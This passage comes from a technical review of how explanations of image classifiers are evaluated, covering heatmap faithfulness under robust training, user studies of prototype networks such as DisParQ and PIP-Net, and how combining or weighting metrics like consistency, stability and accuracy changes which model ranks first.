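The same formula measures alignment, or how closely the heatmap resembles the picture. For a picture with two pixels, (0.8, 0.6), weights of (0.8, 0.6) give a heatmap identical to the picture and a robustness of 1. Weights of (1, −1) give a heatmap that looks nothing like the picture and a robustness of 0.14.

Real networks follow this rule loosely. Etmann and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and on handwritten digits, and made some more robust than others by penalising large gradients. On ImageNet, the more robust networks had higher median alignment. On the digits, alignment rose with robustness only up to a point. Within a single ImageNet network, they saw no correlation between robustness and alignment across pictures, so a clear heatmap is not evidence that the network is robust on that picture.

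They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In the digit pictures, the zero-valued background adds nothing to the product x · z, even though it can matter. A gap on the left side distinguishes a 3 from an 8, but a map that marked the gap would not score higher for it.

More robustness doesn't always produce a better-looking map. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) compared each network's gradient with the direction in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more realistic. They measured the resemblance with a neural network whose similarity scores tend to match people's judgements. On CIFAR-10, the resemblance grew with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined, and the most robust networks were also much less accurate. The pattern was the same on a version of ImageNet with smaller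 images.

They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of change to a picture. Some changes, such as adding random speckle, make it unlike any natural photograph. Others turn one realistic picture into another, for instance by changing the shape of a beak. Moderate robust training mostly makes the network insensitive to the first kind, which removes the speckle from its gradient. Too much robust training also makes it insensitive to the second kind, which it needs to tell the classes apart.

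Neither Etmann and colleagues nor Srinivas and colleagues asked people to judge the maps. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that claims about robust networks matching human vision rest mostly on visualisations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), human participants rated heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy when adversarial training was combined with smoothing inside the network. With adversarial training alone, the maps were sparser but sometimes left out relevant parts of the object, so a map can look tidy partly because it is incomplete.

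### Whether clearer heatmaps are also more faithful

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are really the important ones. The procedure doesn't involve anyone looking at the maps:

1. Rank each picture's pixels by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels and another that keeps only the same number of bottom-ranked ones.
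3. Train a new network on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the bottom-ranked pixels from the accuracy on the top-ranked ones.

A positive result means that the highlighted pixels contain more information about the class. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the heatmaps were worse than a random ranking. For adversarially trained networks, the result was positive and increased with the size of the perturbations used in training.

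This test has a weakness, because the new networks may learn from pixels that the original network ignored. The paper therefore adds an experiment in which it is known which pixels determine the class. Each picture contains two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other shows a meaningless pattern. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the pictures correctly. Blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so the networks relied on the digit.

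The ordinary networks' heatmaps nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. In this case, the clearer heatmaps were also more faithful. The ordinary networks' heatmaps seem to highlight the pattern because the digit appears in that position in other pictures. When the digit was always at the top, they too highlighted only the digit.

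The gradient of an ordinary network correctly measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, but it is a mistake to read it as a list of the pixels that decided the prediction. Robust training makes the gradient a more faithful guide to those pixels, at least on these datasets.

A clear heatmap doesn't necessarily reflect what a network has learned. Guided Backpropagation produces clear maps, but they hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Training a network to be robust can also make its heatmaps clearer, but the robust network usually classifies less accurately than the ordinary one and may rely on different features. If a hospital trained a robust copy of its model just to get clearer heatmaps, they would describe the copy and might not explain the original model's predictions.

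A faithful heatmap can also look worse. Srinivas and colleagues point out that when the background is related to the class, even the best possible classifier should be sensitive to the background. If gulls usually appear over water, a faithful heatmap for a gull may highlight the waves, and people who expect it to highlight the beak and wings may rate it poorly.

Even when a heatmap contains the right information, people may not be able to extract it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 participants looked at heatmaps for networks trained on pictures with captions. The networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption, but participants identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, likewise concludes that people can't always tell from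 heatmaps whether a model used the intended features.

### Ratings, a matching task and automatic scores

A user study from October 2026 makes it possible to compare people's ratings, their task performance and automatic scores for the same methods. *DisParQ* introduces a network that divides a picture into regions and assigns each region to one of 1,024 prototypes learned without class labels, with at most 16 prototypes per picture. The study compares this network with PIP-Net and with CFM, whose prototypes come from a network trained on pictures and text.

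The 120 participants each answered 42 questions about images of birds (CUB), cars and PartImageNet objects, without knowing which method they were judging. In half the questions, they saw several patches for one prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same visual feature. In the other half, they saw a prototype and a new picture with four marked regions, and chose the region that matched the prototype, or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model located the prototype.

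On average, participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than those of both other methods. They also did best on the matching task with DisParQ, answering 69.1% correctly, compared with 60.1% for PIP-Net and 51.5% for CFM. The table shows their results on this task beside two automatic scores, all in per cent. Purity, as before, is high if a prototype's best matches show the same part. The part-agreement score, which is different from Huang and colleagues' consistency score, measures whether a prototype covers the same part in every picture.

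| Measure | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right region chosen, birds | 65.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Right region chosen, cars | 72.9 | 63.6 | 56.7 |
| Right region chosen, PartImageNet | 69.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| Purity, birds | 54.5 | 37.3 | 16.1 |
| Part agreement, PartImageNet | 16.3 | 10.2 | 12.4 |

PIP-Net's automatic scores are for a version trained without class labels. Training with labels changes them to 47.0 and 6.4, which doesn't affect the order of the methods.

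DisParQ comes first in every row, so it ranks highest both with people and on automatic scores. The match between the two was weaker in HIVE, where participants' confidence had almost no correlation with automatic scores for heatmaps. This may be partly because the questions and scores in the new study measure similar things, whereas HIVE compared confidence in a prediction with how well a heatmap covered the object.

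DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net depends heavily on the measure. On birds, its purity is 17 points higher, and participants rated its prototypes significantly more consistent. But participants found the right region almost equally often with both methods, in 182 of 280 answers for DisParQ and 178 for PIP-Net. A prototype that shows a head in most patches and a wing in a few would score lower on consistency, but people could still guess that it belongs on the head.

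On PartImageNet, by contrast, participants gave all three methods similarly low ratings, with no significant differences, but they found the right region 16 percentage points more often with DisParQ than with PIP-Net. The paper suggests that consistency is harder to judge on such a varied dataset. Ratings alone would not have shown this difference in how well people could predict the model's matches.

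The rankings also differ on second place for PartImageNet. CFM has a better part-agreement score than PIP-Net, but participants did better with PIP-Net. The paper doesn't report a significance test for these two methods, so the difference of less than five points may be due to chance.

The researchers selected prototypes more fairly than most earlier papers did. They drew test pictures at random and took one of the four prototypes that mattered most for each prediction, rather than hand-picking examples. But for each type of question, the three survey versions together covered only seven prototypes per method on each dataset. The large number of participants makes the results for those prototypes reliable, but another seven could give different results, especially on birds, where two of the methods were close. DisParQ may also have had an advantage in the matching task because its regions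 never overlap, which could make the four options easier to tell apart.

In the matching task, participants predict the model's behavior, but only where it finds a match. With Hoffmann and colleagues' compressed bird images, participants could have pointed to the right part of the bird every time without noticing that the score depended on the compression.

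## Using several criteria together

Each way of testing an explanation misses faults that another might catch, so several groups have proposed using many tests at once. They then have to decide what to do with a network that does well on some tests and badly on others.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and Seifert organise the tests by the Co-12 properties, twelve qualities of an explanation whose names all begin with "Co". The table defines each one and shows where the three usual criteria belong.

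| Property | Meaning | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | how faithfully the explanation describes the model | – |
| Completeness | how much of the model's behaviour it covers | – |
| Consistency | whether a retrained copy of the model gives the same explanation | – |
| Continuity | whether similar inputs get similar explanations | robustness scores |
| Contrastivity | how well it separates one outcome from another | – |
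| Covariate complexity | how hard its features are to understand | visual inspection |
| Compactness | how long it is | – |
| Composition | how it is presented and organised | – |
| Confidence | whether it includes reliable probabilities | – |
| Context | how relevant it is to the user's needs | visual inspection |
| Coherence | how well it fits what people already believe | visual inspection |
| Controllability | whether the user can change it | – |

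Of the twelve Co-12 properties, robustness scores cover one and visual inspection covers three. Accuracy is not on the list. Coherence is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Huang and colleagues use "consistency" differently from Co-12. Their consistency score measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different pictures, which Co-12 classes as covariate complexity.

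Nauta and Seifert argue that prototype networks have some of these properties by design. For example, the prototype scores fully determine the class, so a different class always comes with a different explanation. The remaining evaluation mostly concerns the patches and the people who look at them. They point out that standard tests need adapting for this. If a prototype stands for a car tyre, blacking out one tyre proves little, because the network can still detect the other three.

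Nauta and Seifert also suggest a test in which people see several patches that match one prototype and one patch that doesn't, and have to find the intruder. In an earlier experiment with learned visual concepts, 97% to 99% of the answers were right, so they would make the task harder by choosing an intruder that slightly resembles the prototype.

Two tests of continuity can disagree. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which researchers cropped or rotated test pictures. ProtoPNet then found different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree's path through its tree stayed the same, so ProtoTree seemed more robust. But on Huang and colleagues' stability score, which measures where the network finds prototypes rather than which ones it finds, ProtoTree does far worse than ProtoPNet with every backbone.

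The Co-12 list is useful for noticing what an evaluation has left out. It doesn't rank networks, because it has no rule for weighing one property against another.

### Twenty-two measures of three networks

Schlinge and colleagues turned much of the list into QuanProto, an open-source library with 22 measures of completeness, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity and compactness. They report accuracy separately and don't combine the measures into a total. To test continuity, the software alters a picture's brightness, contrast and colours and adds noise, compression and blur, all at once. It then checks how much the similarity maps and class scores change. The researchers used outlines of the birds and annotations of their body parts in place of judgements from human participants.

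Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets with the same ResNet-50 backbone. PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four, reaching 74.0% on CUB, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. Its prototypes were also the most distinct from one another and the least affected by the altered pictures. ProtoPNet's patches covered less background, but Schlinge and colleagues call PIP-Net the most interpretable of the three.

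All three networks were several points less accurate than in their original papers, partly because the shared set-up didn't suit them equally well. PIP-Net, for instance, originally used a grid of 28 by 28 cells but had 7 by 7 here. The results compare the networks fairly under common conditions, but they don't show how well each can perform at its best.

Even the length of an explanation depends on how one counts. On CUB, ProtoPool uses 205 prototypes in total, PIP-Net 858 and ProtoPNet 2,000. But the number that reach at least a tenth of the strongest score on a single picture is about 168 for ProtoPool, 68 for PIP-Net and 1,348 for ProtoPNet. By this second count, PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on CUB but the longest on a dataset with only ten kinds of animal, where it uses 71 prototypes, compared with 16 for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoPool.

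*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) uses the same library and gives exact figures for these networks on CUB, with and without cropping the photographs to the bird. Background overlap is the share of the highlighted area that lies outside the bird. The consistency score is QuanProto's own version, which has no 0.8 threshold, so it isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' figures. All results are in per cent.

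| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cropped | 68.6 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| Accuracy, uncropped | 63.5 | 67.2 | 71.8 |
| Background overlap, cropped | 25.8 | 72.8 | 62.2 |
| Background overlap, uncropped | 55.7 | 54.6 | 77.2 |
| Consistency, cropped | 47.1 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Consistency, uncropped | 63.9 | 54.5 | 45.6 |

PIP-Net is the most accurate model on both cropped and uncropped pictures. It is also the most consistent on cropped pictures, but its lead is tiny compared with the variation between ProtoPNet's training runs. On uncropped pictures, ProtoPNet is the most consistent and the least accurate, and PIP-Net is the least consistent.

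QuanProto treats low background overlap as good, but a patch that shows the background is a correct explanation if the network uses the background. The measure therefore depends on both the model and its explanation, so a bad result could come from either.

Meinert and colleagues' own network, ProtoMask, did well on one measure and badly on another. It cuts each picture into segments and processes each one separately, so pixels outside a segment's crop can't affect how well that crop matches a prototype. This deals with much of the problem that Sacha and colleagues call spatial misalignment. ProtoMask was 73.0% accurate and had a background overlap of only 29.6%. Yet its consistency was 6.1%, by far the lowest, partly because the segmentation software rarely cut out the same piece of the bird in different pictures. Choosing networks by consistency alone would therefore rule out ProtoMask,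 even though its highlighted regions are the most tightly tied to its scores.

Schlinge and colleagues also looked at examples. They could often guess from a single picture what a prototype stood for, but for all three networks, including PIP-Net, that picture often didn't match the prototype's closest training picture.

### Averaging nine scores

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoScore, a tool that gives each network nine scores between 0 and 1 and averages them with equal weights into a single score. ProtoScore is mainly for networks whose prototypes represent whole inputs, such as a recording of a heartbeat.

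Seven of the scores come from the Co-12 list. Monke and colleagues leave out completeness and composition, which they consider guaranteed or identical for the methods they compare, controllability, because users can't normally change these networks, and context and coherence, because those require user studies. The two scores they add measure how well the prototypes cover the training data and how clearly the network separates the data into clusters. Robustness therefore makes up one ninth of the total, and none of the scores use human judgement. They report the model's prediction error but don't include it in the total.

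The total score is meant to help researchers choose which methods to take into a user study, not to replace the study. This is a reasonable aim because user studies are expensive. But the total is useful for this only if the automatic scores predict how well people will do, and Nauta and Seifert report that such scores have correlated poorly with people's behaviour. Researchers could therefore eliminate the method that would have helped users most before any user saw it.

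The main example compares two methods, MAP and MSP, on heartbeat recordings labelled normal or abnormal. Monke and colleagues trained five models with each method. MAP's totals are higher, at 0.65 to 0.68 compared with 0.56 to 0.64 for MSP. Almost all of the difference comes from the score for covering the training data, on which four of the five MSP models get zero. The average of the other eight scores is 0.66 for both methods.

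The zeros result partly from the formula. A prototype counts as covering a cluster only if it is closer to the cluster's centre than the average recording is, and one that narrowly misses this threshold adds nothing to the score. Meanwhile, three of the MSP models have a perfect score for correctness, which here means the model always gives a recording the same class as its prototype. Monke and colleagues warn that a total can hide a weakness in a property that is critical for a particular use.

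Another choice is hidden in the score for compactness:

compactness = exp(−0.08 × (number of prototypes − 1))

In ProtoScore, four prototypes get 0.79 and ten get 0.49. ProtoPool's 202 prototypes and ProtoPNet's 2,000 would both get almost zero, although one explanation is ten times as long as the other. Using ProtoScore on birds would require replacing the constant 0.08, and the new constant would affect the ranking as a weight does.

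### How the weights decide the winner

Three systems that Huang and colleagues tested on CUB show how much a combined judgement depends on the weight given to each criterion. Each system sums the class scores of several networks. The figures are percentages.

| System | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ProtoTrees | 16.8 | 18.5 | 87.2 | 40.8 |
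| Combined TesNet | 54.4 | 63.2 | 86.2 | 67.9 |
| Combined ProtoPNet | 23.9 | 57.7 | 84.8 | 55.5 |

TesNet ranks first when the three measures are weighted equally. It beats ProtoPNet on all three, so ProtoPNet cannot rank first under any weighting. That leaves a choice between TesNet and the five ProtoTrees, which are one point more accurate.

Suppose accuracy gets a weight of w and the other two measures share the rest equally:

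total = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × (consistency + stability) / 2

The ProtoTrees gain 1.0 × w over TesNet from their higher accuracy. They lose 41.15 × (1 − w) because their consistency and stability average 17.65, compared with TesNet's 58.8. Their combined score is higher only if w is greater than 41.15 / 42.15, or about 97.6%.

The figure that makes TesNet look like an overwhelming winner depends on the scales of the measures. The three systems differ by at most 2.4 points in accuracy and by almost 45 in stability, so a weight of one third gives accuracy very little influence. A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. TesNet then scores 1 on consistency and stability and 0.58 on accuracy, while the ProtoTrees score 0 on consistency and stability and 1 on accuracy. With these scores, the ProtoTrees win if accuracy has more than about 71%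 of the weight. Rescaling can therefore change which system wins without any change in the systems or in how much anyone values accuracy.

Rescaling also has a drawback, since the result depends on which systems are compared. Adding a very inaccurate network would widen the accuracy range, so the one-point difference between TesNet and the ProtoTrees would have less effect on the result.

The systems also use different networks. The ProtoTrees all use a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, while the other two systems each combine a VGG, a ResNet and a DenseNet. The ProtoTrees' one-point advantage in accuracy could easily come from the pretraining.

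The criteria don't need to be weighted against each other when one system scores best on all of them. Three copies of Huang and colleagues' own network, with the same backbone and pretraining as the ProtoTrees, reach 56.7% consistency, 67.4% stability and 88.3% accuracy, beating all three systems in the table on every measure.

Using ranks avoids the problem of units but hides how large the differences are. *OPAL* describes its network's profile as well balanced because it comes second on both consistency and stability. LucidPPN is more consistent but less stable, and PIP-Net is the reverse. The three networks tie if we add up their ranks on the two scores. If we average the scores instead, OPAL comes last with 63.2%, behind PIP-Net with 69.8% and LucidPPN with 68.8%.

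### Tuning for accuracy and prototype quality at once

Researchers can also build the combination into the search for a good network. Willard and colleagues did this with ProtoPNeXt, a framework for assembling and tuning prototype networks. Their software tries out settings such as the learning rate and the number of prototypes per class, and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Besides the accuracy-only search, they ran a joint search that maximised

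accuracy × (consistency + stability + sparsity) / 3

where sparsity is high if the network uses few prototypes. The product means that relative changes count equally. A network that loses 5% of its accuracy has to improve its prototype score by slightly more than 5% to come out ahead. A product also favours balance. A network with 0.6 on both parts gets 0.36, while one with 0.9 and 0.3 gets only 0.27, although both have an average of 0.6.

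The small accuracy changes reported earlier, between +1.3 and −1.5 percentage points, come from comparing the most accurate network that each search found. An appendix gives the results of instead choosing the network with the best joint score. The table compares the two choices for simple prototypes, listing accuracy and then the prototype score, both in per cent.

| Backbone | Accuracy-only search, most accurate | Joint search, most accurate | Joint search, best joint score |
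|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 80.7 / 60.0 | 79.2 / 73.6 | 77.9 / 85.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4 / 67.6 | 86.2 / 81.4 | 83.8 / 85.9 |
| VGG-19 | 74.1 / 50.6 | 73.5 / 63.6 | 69.8 / 87.8 |

The networks in the last column are the best by the search's own standard, and they are 2.6 to 4.3 points less accurate than the networks from the accuracy-only search. With deformable prototypes, the change in accuracy ranges from +0.6 to −5.7 points. So a large part of the improvement in prototype quality comes with almost no loss of accuracy, and the rest lowers accuracy noticeably. With VGG-19, moving from the middle column to the last raises the prototype score by 24 points and lowers accuracy by almost four. Whether that gain justifies the loss depends on what the network is for, and Willard and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weighting may not suit a given task.

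They also show that the prototypes of a jointly tuned network look better. In their examples, the prototypes cover smaller regions and stick to one part of the bird. The researchers judged this by eye, without a user study.

### When a score becomes a target

A high score is good evidence that a network has good prototypes only if having them is the easiest way to get that score. Once researchers train or select networks for a score, they will find any easier way that exists. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target.

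ProtoPNeXt's prototype score can be high even when the prototype patches don't show what the network used, because its three parts (consistency, stability and sparsity) measure only where the prototypes land and how many there are. Suppose a network has one prototype per species, and it always lands on the bird's head. All three parts are then 100%, whatever the prototype responds to there. It could be responding to compression traces, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, and multiplying the score by accuracy wouldn't rule this out if the test pictures had the same traces.

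Combining measures prevents some shortcuts, such as stable prototypes that always land on the sky, but training may still lead to others. According to Jia and colleagues, prototypes without special constraints tend to gather on the single region that best separates the classes. A search that rewards consistency and stability could make this crowding worse, because neither score penalises duplicates, whereas Lin and Wright's diversity score does.

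Training for a score can still be appropriate. Nauta and Seifert recommend that designers train prototype networks on the kinds of variation they expect in use. If a hospital's scanners produce slightly different images, a network that has learned to ignore the differences is better for that hospital. But the benefit may not extend to other qualities. PIP-Net, which trains on altered views, did best when Schlinge and colleagues altered the pictures. However, its training has no term for keeping the highlighted area on the bird, and more than 60% of that area was background.

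The usual protection in machine learning is a test set that nobody uses for training or for choosing between models. Similarly, researchers who tune a network for consistency and stability can check its explanations with a test they didn't use in the tuning, such as changing the pixels outside the box or giving people a task with a right answer. ProtoQuant's good results on the pixel test are more convincing for this reason, since Janusz and colleagues attribute them to the existing ability of its unchanged backbone to filter out background noise.

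### Choosing the criterion by purpose

One can ask what the explanation is for instead of looking for the right weights. Monke and colleagues consider correctness and consistency crucial in healthcare and finance, while someone exploring a dataset may care more about how clearly the prototypes separate the classes.

An engineer who wants to find a model's errors needs patches that mark what the network used, even if they look implausible or shift from the head to the stomach. Accuracy matters less at this stage because the engineer will change the model anyway.

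Faults found in the prototypes aren't always easy to repair. Nauta and Seifert suggest letting users switch off unwanted prototypes and measuring whether the model improves. Schlinge and colleagues tried something similar with ProtoPNet's automatic pruning, which is supposed to remove background prototypes. On CUB, pruning removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, accuracy fell by about one point, and the patches covered roughly as much background as before.

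A doctor who uses a model to support a decision needs accurate predictions and some way to recognise the wrong ones. The most relevant test is whether people decide better with the explanation than without it. People's ratings of the explanation are a weak substitute for this test. Nauta and Seifert cite a study of prototype models for text and tables in which participants' ratings didn't predict how well they could anticipate the model's output.

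A doctor also needs to know when a scan is unlike anything in the network's training data. Nauta and Seifert point out that when ProtoTree finds none of its prototypes in an image, it follows its branches to the leftmost leaf and still predicts a class. PIP-Net is designed to give every class a score near zero in that case. Neither accuracy on a standard test set nor a stability score would reveal this difference.

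An auditor checks from outside whether a model follows a rule, for example that it must not use a certain feature. The developer benefits from passing, so scores that the developer could have optimised are weak evidence, and tests with adversarial noise are more useful than tests with random noise. Consistency in the Co-12 sense also matters to an auditor, because if retraining the model produces different explanations, the audit applies only to the copy that was audited. European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but that phrase doesn't specify which measure an auditor should use.

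The main objection to choosing by purpose is that purposes are often mixed. A hospital's engineers, doctors and regulators may all use explanations of the same network, and they can't each have a different network. Even a single doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction is also looking for errors. Researchers could also abuse this approach by waiting until they see the results and then picking the purpose that favours their network.

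Setting a minimum for each measure in advance partly solves this problem. Unlike an average, it doesn't let an excellent stability score make up for patches that mark the wrong pixels, which would mislead the engineer, the doctor and the auditor. The minimums are still somewhat arbitrary. Of the three systems in the weighting example, only TesNet passes with minimums of 86% accuracy and 50% consistency, and none passes if the accuracy minimum is 87%.
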